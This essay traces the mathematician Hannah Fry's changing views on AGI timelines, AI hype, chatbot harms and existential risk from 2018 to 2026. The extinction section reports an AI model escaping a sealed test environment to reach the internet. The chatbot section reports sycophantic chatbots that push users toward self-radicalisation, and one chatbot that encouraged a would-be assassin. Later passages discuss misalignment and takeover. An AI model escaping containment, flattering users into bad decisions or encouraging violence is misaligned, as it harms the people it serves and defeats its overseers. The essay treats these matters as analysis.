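# Hannah Fry on artificial general intelligence, AI hype and existential risk

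## Who Hannah Fry is and what she said about AI in 2018

Hannah Fry (born 1984) is a British mathematician, author and broadcaster who has been explaining artificial intelligence to general audiences since about 2018. She is the University of Cambridge's first Professor of the Public Understanding of Mathematics, hosts Google DeepMind's podcast, and presented the 2026 BBC documentary series *AI Confidential*. In 2018 she told an audience at the Royal Society of Arts that AI capable of threatening humanity was "a long, long way away". Her view of how fast AI is moving has changed a good deal since then. By 2026 she was telling New Scientist that human-level AI is "really not far away at all", as quoted in *videos by others*, a page on Alan Dix's website.

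Fry completed a doctorate in fluid dynamics at University College London (UCL) in 2011 and stayed on to work on the mathematics of cities. She looked for patterns in how people shop, travel, riot and commit crimes, and advised governments, police forces and supermarkets, according to the University of Cambridge's *Hannah Fry joins Cambridge as Professor of the Public Understanding of Mathematics*. One of those projects, with the Metropolitan Police, modelled how the 2011 London riots had spread. When she presented the work in Berlin, the audience asked how she could justify an algorithm that might one day help to suppress peaceful protest. She admitted to the magazine Nautilus, in *We Need an FDA For Algorithms*, that the question "just hadn't occurred to me". That embarrassment turned her towards the ethics of software and led to her 2018 book, *Hello World*.

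She moved to the Cambridge chair on 1 January 2025, saying that researchers have a "moral duty" to engage the people their work affects. By then she had co-presented the BBC Radio 4 science programme *Curious Cases* since 2016. DeepMind launched its podcast in August 2019 with Fry as host (DeepMind, 2019). The first series had eight parts, and its topics included "building safe AI". The production company Whistledown's page, *DeepMind* (2019), lists Google as the client.

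Fry therefore talks about AI in several capacities, and some are better evidence of her views than others. The best evidence is her answers in interviews and what she publishes under her own name. Scripted narration comes second because producers and editors also shape it. Her questions to guests are no evidence of her views, since a presenter may ask an alarmed or sceptical question simply because listeners want to hear the answer.

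Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the range of mental tasks people can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people across almost all mental tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Fry's book is about algorithms, which are sets of instructions that a computer follows to turn data into a result, such as a route, a diagnosis or a risk score.

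### The argument of *Hello World*

Fry's *Hello World* came out in September 2018, with a German edition in 2019. It covers software already used in courts, hospitals, cars and police forces. Fry argues that nobody can judge an algorithm apart from the people who build and use it, because both have faults and those faults interact.

The opening story is about the chess match in May 1997 in which IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. IBM's engineers had programmed the machine to sit idle after it finished calculating, sometimes for minutes, so that it seemed to be struggling. Kasparov misread the machine, lost confidence after it avoided a trap in the second game, and resigned that game instead of fighting for a draw. Fry told Simon Worrall (2018), in *Computers tell us who to date, who to jail*, that most people accept Kasparov was still the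 stronger player, and that he lost because he "allowed himself to be intimidated by the machine".

Ordinary users make the same mistake in less obvious ways. In a September 2018 Guardian column, reposted by Stare Into The Lights My Pretties as *We hold people with power to account. Why not algorithms?*, Fry retells the book's story of Robert Jones, who followed his satnav up a worsening hillside track because he had "no reason not to trust" it. A fence at the top stopped his BMW from going over a 30-metre drop. The book also describes a 2015 experiment in which Robert Epstein's team recruited 2,150 undecided voters in India and gave them a search engine to read about the candidates. The researchers had rigged it to show each group pages favouring one candidate at the top of the results. After a few minutes, 12 per cent more of the participants said they would vote for the candidate the rankings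 favoured, and many believed they had made up their own minds.

Fry's example from the courts, where the stakes are higher, is Christopher Drew Brooks, a 19-year-old whom a Virginia court convicted of statutory rape after a consensual relationship with a 14-year-old girl. An algorithm estimated how likely he was to reoffend. It put heavy weight on age, treated a sexual offence at 19 as a sign of more to come, and recommended about 18 months in jail. Fry says that if Brooks had been 36, and so 22 years older than the girl instead of five, most people would think the crime far worse, but the algorithm would have rated him a low risk and he would have escaped jail. In the Royal Statistical Society's *Conference 2018* (2018), an account of a talk she gave that September, Fry says one would hope for a judge with the foresight to overrule "such an obviously flawed algorithm", but the judge in this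 case increased the sentence on its advice.

Fry told Worrall the result was illogical, which is not quite right. Older offenders may well reoffend less, so an older offender can have a lower forecast of future crime despite having committed a more serious crime. The mistake was to let the forecast decide the punishment, and only a person could have caught it. Even so, Fry told Nautilus that she was "broadly in favor" of algorithms in courtrooms, despite their "massive problems", because engineers can adjust a faulty program, while judges cannot accurately explain how they reach their decisions.

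Fry's remedy is for people and machines to work as partners, with a person able to overrule the machine. Her example in the book is Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of a Soviet early-warning system on the night of 26 September 1983. The computer reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov thought five were too few for a first strike and did not pass on the alarm. When nothing had landed after 23 minutes, he knew the computer was wrong. Fry concludes that a fully automatic system would very probably have started a nuclear war.

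She then describes cases where human judgement did worse than a machine or a formula. In June 2015 a safety system at Alton Towers, a British theme park, halted a full roller-coaster train because an empty car stood on the track ahead. Engineers who believed they had fixed the ride took the warning for a false alarm and overrode it, and the collision seriously injured several passengers. Fry also cites the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 compared human judgement with simple formulas on tasks such as predicting students' grades and patients' mental health. The formulas almost always did better, so letting people overrule them on such tasks adds mistakes.

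Fry said on American radio, in Science Friday's *The Algorithms Around Us* (2018), that people should give up some control if an algorithm can be shown to predict better than they do, a condition she called "quite a big if". She thought software that looks for tumours in biopsy slides might meet it, but that criminal justice called for much more caution. She wanted designers to assume that users will trust machines too much. She told Nautilus that a driver who has sat idle for an hour will take over badly in an emergency, so it is safer to let the person drive and have the computer step in before a crash. She also wanted people to be able to appeal against a computer's decisions about them, and a public regulator, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, to check that an algorithm does what its makers claim and that its benefits outweigh its harms.

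All of this concerns tools built for narrow tasks. The Kirkus review of *Hello World* (2018) opened with "Forget about the singularity", referring to the hypothetical moment when machines outrun human control. Readers who came to hear Fry speak still had the singularity in mind.

### The Royal Society of Arts discussion

During the book tour Fry took questions at the Royal Society of Arts, and at least two people in the audience wanted to know whether AI would bring about the end of the human race. The fullest account is DataIQ's *Why Fry would say IA instead of AI*, a short trade-press report which quotes some of her answers and paraphrases others. She borrowed a comparison from Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist, who had said in 2015 that worrying about evil AI was like worrying about overcrowding on Mars. Then she added an argument of her own: "No-one has even replicated the brain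 of a worm". The worm had 280 neurons, she said, against the billions in a human head, so there were "a lot more pressing concerns". (The usual laboratory worm, *C. elegans*, has 302 neurons. Nothing turns on the difference.)

Ng's comparison is an argument about timing. It works if the danger is remote and there will be time to prepare once it is apparent, but it gives no reason to think the danger isn't real. The worm argument is weaker, because the failure to reproduce a worm's nervous system was a poor guide to what software would be able to do next. Engineers had already built machines that beat people at demanding mental tasks without copying any brain, such as Deep Blue, which appears in the first pages of Fry's own book.

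Fry's view that general intelligence was far off was nonetheless common in 2018, even among people who took extinction seriously. That August, in *Vision Interview*, Hulme (2018) interviewed Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In Vision's *Artificial Intelligence*, a text of the conversation, Ó hÉigeartaigh says that AI is "currently nowhere near" general intelligence and that experts disagree about how long it will take, but he thought the prospect worth studying. Others were at least as dismissive as Fry. In *Worried about AI taking over the world?*, Eleni Vasilaki (2018), a professor of computational neuroscience at Sheffield, answered the question of whether to be afraid of AI with a plain "no".

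An audience member objected that many AI researchers had criticised the Mars comparison, and that they were worried about bugs in the software, not evil AI. Fry replied that people who voice such fears may have an ulterior motive, since there is money to be made if the public thinks evil AI is around the corner. A company selling driverless cars, for instance, profits if people believe that its staff "really understand how sentient AI works".

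Fry's reply was about evil, sentient machines, but the challenger had set evil aside and asked about faulty software. A motive for spreading a belief is also not evidence that the belief is false, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, for one, was not selling cars. DataIQ's report is brief, so she may have said more than it records. But her reply is odd because elsewhere she accepted the challenger's premise that software can do harm without malice. Petrov's computer had no intentions and nearly caused a nuclear war. Facebook's personalised news feed, she told Nautilus on the same tour, had damaged national debate "without anybody ever being malicious or having ill intent". She had not yet applied that reasoning to algorithms more powerful than those of 2018.

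Fry had better reasons to distrust AI sales claims than the exchange suggests. While researching the book, she met the head of a company that claimed its neural network could find a single word in a film script which, if changed, would raise box-office takings. When she asked for proof, he said that a film franchise had dropped a big star because of his algorithm. Fry pointed out that this proved only that people believed the algorithm. At the Royal Society of Arts, she said that the words "AI" add 10 per cent to the funding a project can get, though the figure seems to be a joke rather than a measurement. When someone suggested "intelligent assistance" as a more honest name, she agreed at once. She said that the world had so far seen "a revolution in computational statistics".

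Fry used the phrase again in her Prospect column *Beware the perils of artificial intelligence*, dated 13 December 2018, where she called AI "merely a revolution in computational statistics". Because she wrote the column herself, it is firmer evidence of her view than a reporter's notes. She argued that statistics deals in uncertainty, so a statistical machine will always make some errors, and how much they matter depends on where people use it. Her example was a test in which the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's face-recognition software to compare 535 members of Congress with a database of 25,000 criminal mugshots. The software wrongly matched 28 of the members, about one in twenty. She wrote that this might be acceptable for spotting celebrities at a royal wedding, but not where a match can lead to an arrest. "Computational statistics" was a fair description of how machine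 learning works, but it left open how much a machine built on statistics might eventually be able to do.

Fry later presented the harder question of how to make sure that a very capable machine acts on human values once people set it loose. Researchers call this the control problem, or alignment. In 2021 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on AI, and *Rutherford and Fry on Living with AI*, a programme from The Curious Cases of Rutherford & Fry, took this question from the last lecture. With her co-presenter Adam Rutherford and guests including Brian Christian, author of *The Alignment Problem*, Fry asked whether a long list of rules would be enough or whether a machine would need broad moral principles, and if so, whose. The programme was scripted, so it is thin evidence of her opinions, but it does show that she had come across the problem of capable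 machines going wrong without malice a year before ChatGPT appeared.

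## How near she thinks AGI is, and what she calls hype

By July 2024, Fry no longer treated powerful AI as a distant matter. That month she gave an interview to the Chartered IIA, the professional body for internal auditors (*Interview with Professor Hannah Fry*). She compared the moment to March 2020, when people who understood epidemics were stocking up on tins and toilet roll while "everyone else was still meeting friends in the pub". She said people who understood the new technology were already preparing, and the rest were a long way behind.

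She was not yet talking about AGI, though. She expected people and machines to work together and get far more done, as biologists were already doing with an AI-generated database of protein structures that spared them years of laboratory work. She did not see AI as a "deity", but thought it was good at projects with plenty of data and "a clear definition of what success looks like". She was "not so worried" about economies and employment collapsing completely, because she thought workers who used AI would replace those who didn't.

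The interviewer also asked whether people should fear machines becoming conscious and making humanity redundant. Fry replied that Gemini and ChatGPT were no more likely to become conscious than Wikipedia. Her reply answers only half of the question, since a machine could make many people redundant without being conscious. At the Royal Society of Arts in 2018, she similarly answered a question about faulty software by talking about sentient AI.

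In December 2025, Fry spoke about AGI in her own remarks, in the closing narration of Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). She told listeners that "AGI is not a distant thought experiment anymore" and that humanity was standing "right on the bend of the curve". She added that if the dates given by Legg, DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, were anything like correct, there might be no time for slow reflection. This is weaker evidence than an interview answer, because it is narration for a DeepMind programme and the urgency depends on Legg's dates. But it fits what she had told the auditors, and during the episode she put the March 2020 comparison to Legg, who said it did feel a bit like that.

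The curve she had in mind is an exponential, which grows by the same proportion in every equal stretch of time and so, strictly, has no bend. The apparent bend on a graph moves when the scale of the axes changes, so the image conveys urgency without indicating a date. The comparison with the pandemic has another weakness. Epidemiologists in March 2020 knew that cases were multiplying because each infected person was infecting more than one other, but nobody has an equally simple law for AI. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told Fry in the next episode that progress was somewhere between exponential growth and levelling off. In StationLM's *The Future of Intelligence with Demis Hassabis (Co-founder and CEO of DeepMind)* (2025), a transcript of that conversation, he says new models no longer double their scores on every test but still improve enough to justify the investment.

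Fry gave her own view in a February 2026 interview with Bethan Ackerley for New Scientist. According to the magazine's description of the video, which *videos by others* reproduces, she said AGI was now "really not far away at all" and expected "seismic changes" within five to ten years. She gave no date for AGI itself.

She also expected AI to upend the economy, which is much gloomier than what she had told the auditors. The two statements don't strictly conflict, since an economy can go through an upheaval without collapsing. But her reassurance in 2024 assumed that a person using AI would still be worth employing. If software becomes as good as most people at everything done on a computer, an employer may need far fewer of them. Legg had told her, for example, that within a few years a company that once needed 100 software engineers might need 20. He thought plumbers would be safe for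 longer, because robots would take years to match a plumber's skill and even longer to match the price.

### What would count as AGI

Fry's claim that AGI is "not far away" depends heavily on how she defines it, and New Scientist calls her definition "somewhat hazy". Her working definition is AI that is at least as good as most humans at any task involving a computer. The magazine paraphrases her as thinking that "we're almost there" by that standard.

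This leaves out everything people do with their hands. Bloomberg Originals' *What Does the AI Boom Really Mean for Humanity?*, a film Fry presented in September 2024, used a much more demanding definition. According to a summary of the film, AGI means AI that aims to outperform humans in every domain, and the roboticist Sergey Levine suggests that AI may not reach superintelligence until it can physically interact with the world. Nobody could have said in early 2026 that AI was almost there by that definition. In 2018 Fry had used a different standard, copying a brain, and argued that nobody had managed to copy even a worm's. So her move from "a long, long way away" to "not far away" comes partly from using a less demanding standard, although AI had plainly improved a great deal too.

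Legg's definition is close to Fry's but more detailed. He defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. He told Fry it was probably about two years away, though it could be one or five, and he stood by his forecast since 2009 of a 50 per cent chance by 2028. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human thought, including the ability to invent a new theory in physics or write a great symphony. He expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. He said he had never found a satisfactory definition of superintelligence, the stage beyond full AGI.

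Legg also proposed a two-stage test for minimal AGI. First, researchers would assemble a large set of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which they knew how well people typically perform. An AI that did worse than that on any task would fail. If it passed, a team of people would spend a month or two, or longer, searching for an ordinary mental task it could not do, and they could look inside the system. If they found one, the AI would fail. If they found none after months of trying, Legg would say that AGI had arrived for most practical purposes.

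The second stage matters because a developer can train a system to pass a known list of tasks. Legg had the same worry about rival definitions that Fry read to him, one of which was the ability to turn $100,000 into $1 million. He said a trading program might manage that but be unable to do anything else.

Fry has no comparable procedure, so it is harder to say what would prove her right. The word "most" makes her standard easy to meet on specialist work, since most people cannot write software or draft a merger agreement, but "any" means that an AI would fail if it kept getting a single ordinary computer task wrong. How close AI is to meeting the standard also depends on what she means by a task. "Almost there" was a reasonable judgement in February 2026 if a task is a single piece of work, such as answering a letter or fixing a spreadsheet, but much more doubtful if it means holding down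 a remote job for a year. New employees learn as they go, and Legg and Hassabis had both told her two months earlier that AI systems could not yet do this well. They called this continual learning, and Hassabis thought AGI would need it.

Legg also said that the systems of late 2025, when shown a picture of a red car and a blue car, were poor at working out that the blue one might be bigger and only look smaller because it was further away. They also had trouble counting the lines that met at a point in a diagram. He expected engineers to fix these faults within a few years. Most people can do both tasks on a screen, so an AI with these faults would not meet Fry's definition of AGI or Legg's.

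Legg also said that when people give him very different dates for AGI, he often finds that they define it differently but agree with him about what is going to happen. Differing definitions probably explain some of the disagreement with Fry, but not all of it. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who wrote a well-known book on existential risk, told Wiblin (2026) in July that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, raises a more basic doubt in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, arguing that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. If she is right, a high score on a set of tests is poor evidence that AGI is near, and a search like the one in Legg's second stage should count for more.

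### Why she still calls AI oversold

Fry said AGI was close in a New Scientist video titled *AI Isn't as Powerful as We Think*, and she sees no contradiction in that. According to an online summary of the same title, she argued in the video that AI is closer to "a really capable spreadsheet" than to a creature. She has also compared it to a forklift.

Fry has complained about AI hype since at least 2018, when she wrote in her Prospect column that it had gone "into overdrive". That year, IBM's Watson system turned out to be recommending "unsafe and incorrect" cancer treatments. She conceded that companies would sell fewer home assistants and self-driving cars if AI were called statistics. In 2021 she criticized a fridge sold as "AI ready", a label that gives buyers no information about what the fridge can do. These complaints were about products that did less than their sellers implied. By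 2026 AI products could do a great deal, and her complaint had shifted to what people believe AI is. New Scientist describes her as warning against treating AI as god-like, with "untouchable knowledge".

That complaint is compatible with almost any level of ability. A forklift can lift more than any weightlifter and a spreadsheet can add faster than any accountant, but nobody asks either for advice about a marriage. Fry's definition of AGI helps her case because it sets the bar at the ability of most humans, and few people would accept an average colleague's opinion without question. Her remark to the auditors about a clear definition of success also suggests a sensible rule. People can rely on AI for tasks with a right answer that somebody can check, as far as the checks allow, but its skill at other things is no reason to defer to it on questions without such an answer, which include most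 decisions about love or work.

The rule will be hard to follow, because even an AI that only just met Fry's definition would be far better than any person at some things. Legg pointed out that existing systems could already use about 150 languages. People naturally assume that something so knowledgeable is also wise, though they never assumed this about the forklift.

A more serious objection is that a forklift has a driver who decides what to lift and where to put it down, while an AI agent gets a goal and works out the steps for itself. Legg told Fry that AI was moving in this direction, from systems that answer questions to systems that can write a piece of software or plan a trip to Mexico. In BBC Science Focus' *'I don’t think it’s that weird'*, an interview about her 2026 BBC series, Fry herself asks what would happen if somebody set up an agent and it "shuts down the power to Spain".

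She could fairly answer that an agent may cause a blackout without wanting anything, just as the Soviet computer in her 2018 book raised a false alarm without wanting a war. That would preserve the point she seems to care about most, that AI is not a creature, but the forklift comparison would still be a poor guide to the danger. People stay safe around a forklift by training the driver and keeping out of the way. With an agent, they also need to know what it is likely to do when nobody is watching. Legg wants researchers to be able to look inside a system and see what it was "really trying to do", so they can tell an honest mistake from deliberate harm.

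### General relativity and the mathematics of 2026

Fry also told New Scientist that there was a limit to what AI could discover. The video's summary describes this limit using the distinction between interpolation (filling in between known points) and extrapolation (going beyond them). In mathematics, she argued, AI is excellent at finding unexplored connections within existing human knowledge, but it still needs people to extend that knowledge and come up with new abstractions. She said that an AI given everything people knew up to 1900 would not produce general relativity.

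Einstein completed general relativity in 1915. It explains gravity as a curving of space and time, whereas Newton had described a force that pulls across a distance. Much of what Einstein needed existed by 1900. Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry of curved spaces in the 1850s, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit drifted slightly from Newton's predictions. The decisive idea came in 1907, when Einstein realised that a person in free fall would not feel their own weight, and so that gravity and acceleration might be the same thing. Fry's example is well chosen, because the theory required new concepts, and more calculation with Newton's would not have been enough.

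It also shows how hard her line is to draw. With hindsight, one could describe general relativity as an unexplored connection between Riemann's geometry and the problem of gravity, both of which were known in 1900. In practice, a model trained only on writing from before 1900 would also have far less to learn from than a modern one, so if it failed, the shortage of text might be the reason.

The test has no bearing on whether AGI is near in Fry's sense, since almost everyone alive in 1900 would have failed it. It is a test of Legg's full AGI. When Fry asked him whether AI would one day theorise as Einstein did, he said he thought so and argued from physics. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while a data centre can draw 200 megawatts, ten million times as much. Signals in the brain travel at around 30 metres a second, while those in a data centre can approach the speed of light, about ten million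 times faster. These differences are a good reason to think the human brain is not the upper limit of intelligence, but a much weaker reason to expect new concepts from any particular machine, since a data centre running ordinary spreadsheets would have the same advantages.

Others have shared Fry's doubt. Miles Cranmer, a Cambridge researcher, asked why physics is so much better than machine learning at generalising to cases unlike those already seen. *Relativity wasn't in the training set* (Cranmer, 2025) gives the example of a neural network trained to detect pneumonia from medical images. Researchers later discovered that it was relying on background text instead of the lungs. Hassabis, too, told Fry that current models start from what people have put on the internet, and that an AI which discovers knowledge for itself would be "the next step".

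In late April 2026, a 23-year-old amateur, Liam Price, used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, with a method that experts thought was new, according to The Spectator's *AI is revolutionising mathematics* (2026). Price had no advanced mathematical training, so he probably did not devise the method himself.

Not every success of AI in mathematics bears on Fry's claim. The Spectator also reports that the start-up Math, Inc. announced in March that its systems had formally verified work by the mathematician Maryna Viazovska, which means putting it into a form in which a computer can check every step. That makes the result more certain, but the result was already known, whereas Price's solution was new.

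On the plainest reading, it refutes her. Extending the map of knowledge ought to include establishing something nobody knew, especially when the problem had gone unsolved for decades. If the method was also new, ChatGPT did more than apply a familiar technique in a new area. Fry could reply that the solution only drew out what was already implicit in accepted mathematics, but that is true of every theorem people have proved, so by that standard human mathematicians have done little but interpolate.

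Her claim about new abstractions is harder to dismiss. Erdős posed the problem decades before any AI worked on it. A proof or counterexample can settle a question without changing the concepts used to ask it, whereas Einstein changed the concept of gravity. In *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics*, Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026) describe AI as suggesting intermediate results that help bridge the gap between what is known and what mathematicians still need to show, which sounds very like Fry's unexplored connections. They also point out that "experiments" in mathematics are cheap, fast and digital. A computer can check a proof line by line, so mathematics meets Fry's old condition of a clear definition of success better than almost any other subject, whereas a new theory of gravity must also agree with measurements of the real world.

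The broad version of her claim, that AI cannot extend human knowledge, was therefore wrong within months, but the narrow version, that it does not create new abstractions, is still open. If mathematicians find a new concept in an AI's proof and start using it to ask questions of their own, that would be evidence against the narrow version too. She made both claims in February, before Price's solution, and the summary may have made her sound more categorical than she was. According to the summary, she also thought researchers had neglected two promising approaches: reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, and formal languages such as Lean, which make possible the kind of computer checking that Math, Inc. carried out.

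## Extinction, catastrophe and the harms already happening

Fry's greatest fear about AI does not depend on AGI arriving. When BBC Science Focus asked in February 2026 what scared her most, she said AI could pull people away from one another and from "what it is to be human". She thought this "much more quietly dangerous" than something like self-driving cars. A car crash is visible and usually investigated, whereas a man who slowly stops phoning his friends because a chatbot is easier company may not think anything has gone wrong.

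She was promoting her three-part documentary series *AI Confidential*, which began on BBC Two that month. The Irish Times' review of the first episode, *AI Confidential with Hannah Fry* (2026), described her concern, in the reviewer's own phrase, as the fear that machine intelligence was "stealing our souls". Fry herself describes the danger in more practical terms and explains how it works.

### How a chatbot leads people astray

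It begins with anthropomorphism, treating a machine as if it had a human mind, feelings or intentions. According to *AI Isn't as Powerful as We Think*, the online summary of her New Scientist interview, Fry thinks people evolved to do this with anything that seems sociable, and chatbots trigger the habit because they use language. She had met an otherwise ordinary woman who was sure that AI was a new alien species and that humans had to bring it safely into the world. The summary presents this as the normal human response to anything that talks, which seems too strong. Plenty of people thank a chatbot without believing anyone is there. But they may still feel that it has understood them, and the rest of Fry's account depends only on that feeling.

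Chatbots tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. It arises partly because developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them. Fry gives the example of someone describing an argument to a chatbot, which has only one side of the story. A human therapist would sympathise but might also suggest another way of looking at it. The chatbot is more likely to back the user, who comes away more certain of being right. Fry told Science Focus that this makes it "incredibly easy to end up self-radicalising".

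Finally, people act on the advice. *AI can do some superhuman things but so can forklifts*, a summary of the same New Scientist interview, reports that some people ended relationships after using AI as a therapist and others lost money by relying on it too much. The other summary adds that people left their jobs.

These are anecdotes, and Fry gives no figure for how common such cases are. Some of the relationships would have ended anyway, and friends also take sides after hearing only one account of a quarrel. But a friend may know the other person and will eventually tire of the subject, while a chatbot is available every night for as long as the user wants to talk. Fry also expects the problem to persist for commercial reasons, because users leave if developers make a chatbot more candid, but make bad decisions if it stays agreeable. She tells chatbots to push back and point out her biases,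 and has to repeat the instruction during a conversation because they soon become agreeable again.

The first episode of *AI Confidential with Hannah Fry*, listed as "The Boy Who Tried to Kill the Queen", covers a far more extreme case. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, got into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He had told his chatbot girlfriend that he was an assassin, and the chatbot had encouraged him. His case includes every step in Fry's account, but the judge who sentenced him found that he had become psychotic, so it is a poor guide to what chatbots do to most people.

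For the same episode Fry went to the Netherlands to meet Jacob Von Lier and his AI girlfriend. She told Science Focus that she would not have an AI romance herself, but "I don't think it's that weird". She saw a range of such relationships, from something like interactive romantic fiction at the mild end to a person in love with what they took for a human-like being, to the exclusion of every other relationship. She also said that forbidding people to treat AI as a friend would not help those who are lonely now.

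Fry changed her mind during filming about Justin Harrison's invention, an AI that recreates the voices of dead people so that their relatives can talk to them. She had read his remarks about getting rid of grief, thought them outlandish, and arrived feeling "a bit prickly". Her father had died a couple of months earlier, and she cried on camera. She came to think that the tool might help in the most acute stage of grief, especially after a sudden death, though she remained uneasy that it makes money from people at their most vulnerable. She objects to AI that replaces other people, but accepts that it may not do that for someone who has nobody to talk to.

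In the second episode, about self-driving cars, Fry meets Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in an Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona in March 2018. Vasquez's job was to sit behind the wheel and take over if the automated system failed. Prosecutors charged her but not Uber, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The case supports Fry's warning in her *Hello World* interviews about drivers who have sat idle, and the episode raises the question of who should bear responsibility. The third episode looks at health insurance algorithms and the case of Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with murdering an insurance executive. The concerns in both episodes don't depend on machines more capable than those already in use.

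### Spain's electricity and the takeover joke

Fry thinks that AI could cause a catastrophe, and her example involves AI agents. She told Science Focus that people would soon have an agent that could choose a holiday to suit their diary and budget, negotiate with travel agents and book it. When a customer's agent deals with a company's agent, she said, the customer cannot know that the agents will act in the customer's interest. She then said that something catastrophic could happen because so much infrastructure relies on the internet, and asked what would happen if somebody's agent shut down the power to Spain.

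She conflated two different problems here. An agent that favours the travel company costs the customer money, but she did not explain how that could lead to a national blackout. One plausible route is that programs reacting to one another at high speed can produce results that none of their owners intended. On 6 May 2010 automated trading helped to drive American share prices down by about 9 per cent within minutes, before most of them recovered. Agents with access to control systems could cause similar disruption to equipment that is harder to restart than a stock market.

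By September 2026 there was a real incident to compare with Fry's example. An OpenAI model escaped from what was supposed to be a sealed test environment and gained access to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, reports the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's view that this happened because OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left a route to the internet. On that account, it was the kind of accident Fry had in mind, in which an agent does something its operators did not intend while they are not paying attention. She had said in February that companies knew about the risk and were trying to design around it, but evidently they were not always succeeding.

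Even a national blackout is far short of extinction. Mainland Spain lost power in April 2025, in a blackout not caused by AI, and had most of it back by the next morning. When Science Focus asked Fry whether "the bots" would take over the world, she replied, "Not if I have anything to do with it!" She said that AI could be really bad, but that people could use it for good if they did so responsibly. It might make nuclear fusion work, provide unlimited clean water, turn the Sahara back into rainforest and cure every disease. She said none of this would happen in the next ten minutes, but it was "on the table" and "as much a fantasy as AIs taking over".

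Though that last remark could be read as dismissing takeover, she seems to regard both takeover and abundance as possible and neither as a forecast. She had just said that abundance was on the table, so if the two are equally fantastic, takeover must be on the table too. She gave no reason for thinking them equally likely, and they are not independent. An AI that could cure all diseases and redesign the world's energy supply would have to be far more capable than people at research and engineering, and those abilities would make it dangerous if its aims were wrong. Better prospects for the kind of abundance she describes therefore make takeover harder to treat as a fantasy.

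She did not say how likely extinction is, whether people could permanently lose control of AI, or what she would regard as evidence that they were about to. A light answer was reasonable in a popular science magazine interview that asked about "the bots", and the interviewer did not press her.

### Why she thinks worry is useful

Fry's comparison of AI with the Y2K bug, in the New Scientist interview, is a better guide to her attitude than the joke. Many computers stored years as two digits, so engineers feared that on 1 January 2000 they would read the year as 1900, disrupting banks, airlines and power stations. Programmers spent years finding and fixing the faulty code. Little went wrong on the day, and many people decided it had been a false alarm. Fry disagrees, according to *AI Isn't as Powerful as We Think*. She thinks worry is productive because it gets people to do the work that prevents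 harm, and that the best outcome for AI would be that people had worried enough. She made the same point to Science Focus without the comparison: "There's power in the worry. We should be worried."

This is a big change from 2018, when her comparison with overcrowding on Mars implied that worrying about dangerous AI was a waste of effort for now. By 2026 she thought a lack of worry was the greater danger. Her priorities have changed less. DataIQ quoted her in 2018 as saying "There are more pressing concerns than evil AI", and in 2026 she still put a harm from existing products first.

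Y2K was a much easier problem, however. Engineers knew what caused the fault and when it would strike, and they could test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward. Nobody knows when an AI might become dangerous in the way Stuart Russell fears, and nobody has a repair they can test in advance with the same confidence. There is also some doubt about how much harm the Y2K work averted, because some countries that prepared much less also had few failures.

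Worry also has to reach people who can act on it. In the 1990s, worry about Y2K reached programmers and managers who could pay them. A television viewer who worries about AI agents cannot correct their code, so Fry's argument works only if public worry puts pressure on companies and governments. The comparison at least explains how she can ask people to worry without predicting disaster, since a Y2K programmer did not need to believe that the banks would collapse.

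### The gorilla film on BBC Two

Television listings in autumn 2026 could have given the impression that Fry had become much more alarmed. BBC Two showed *The Future with Hannah Fry* on 28 October. The Irish Times asked in the headline of *The Future with Hannah Fry on BBC Two* (2026) whether AI might do to people what people had done to gorillas by putting them in zoos.

The programme was very probably two years old. Fry had already made a series of that name for Bloomberg. Its second series opened on 12 September 2024, according to Series Reminder's *The Future With Hannah Fry*, with an episode that Episode Calendar's *The Future With Hannah Fry* lists as "Super Intelligence". Windfall Films, the production company, says in *The Future with Hannah Fry Series 2* that Fry travels to Berkeley to see robots learning about the world and to MIT to explore what intelligence is. Those scenes match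 the film that Bloomberg Originals put online on 13 September 2024, which also begins with gorillas. The BBC may have re-edited the film, but the broadcast is not good evidence of what Fry thought in October 2026.

The film opens by explaining that humans and gorillas shared an ancestor about 10 million years ago. This introduces an argument by Russell, the Reith lecturer on AI, which he calls the gorilla problem. Gorillas are stronger than people, but people are more intelligent, so gorillas' survival now depends on what people decide to do. If people build machines more intelligent than themselves, they may end up in the gorillas' position. Podcasts Distilled's *The man who wrote the book on AI*, a summary of a later interview with Russell, defines the problem in much the same way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was using the example by 2015.

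Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, objects that the comparison gives listeners a picture of helplessness without explaining what the machine could do or how that would give it power over people who resisted. The complaint is fair, since gorillas did not design humans, test them or have a way to switch them off. But the comparison does show that a species can lose control of its future without anyone wishing it harm. People have destroyed much of the gorillas' forest for farmland and timber, and few of them had anything against gorillas. Fry's insistence that AI is not a creature therefore does not answer Russell, who worries about a capable system pursuing the wrong objective.

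The film's warning about misalignment and its call for rules as strict as those for medicines also come from Russell. The closing remarks are more likely to reflect Fry's own views, although our source for them is a machine-made summary and producers help to shape such scripts. In them she compares the most advanced AI to a spreadsheet, as she did again in 2026. She acknowledges that many people worry about a future takeover, but names racial bias and fake news as the immediate risks. If those were her own priorities in 2024, her view of the most serious present-day harm had shifted within two years from what AI gets wrong to its effect on relationships.

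### Between those who fear extinction and those who call it a distraction

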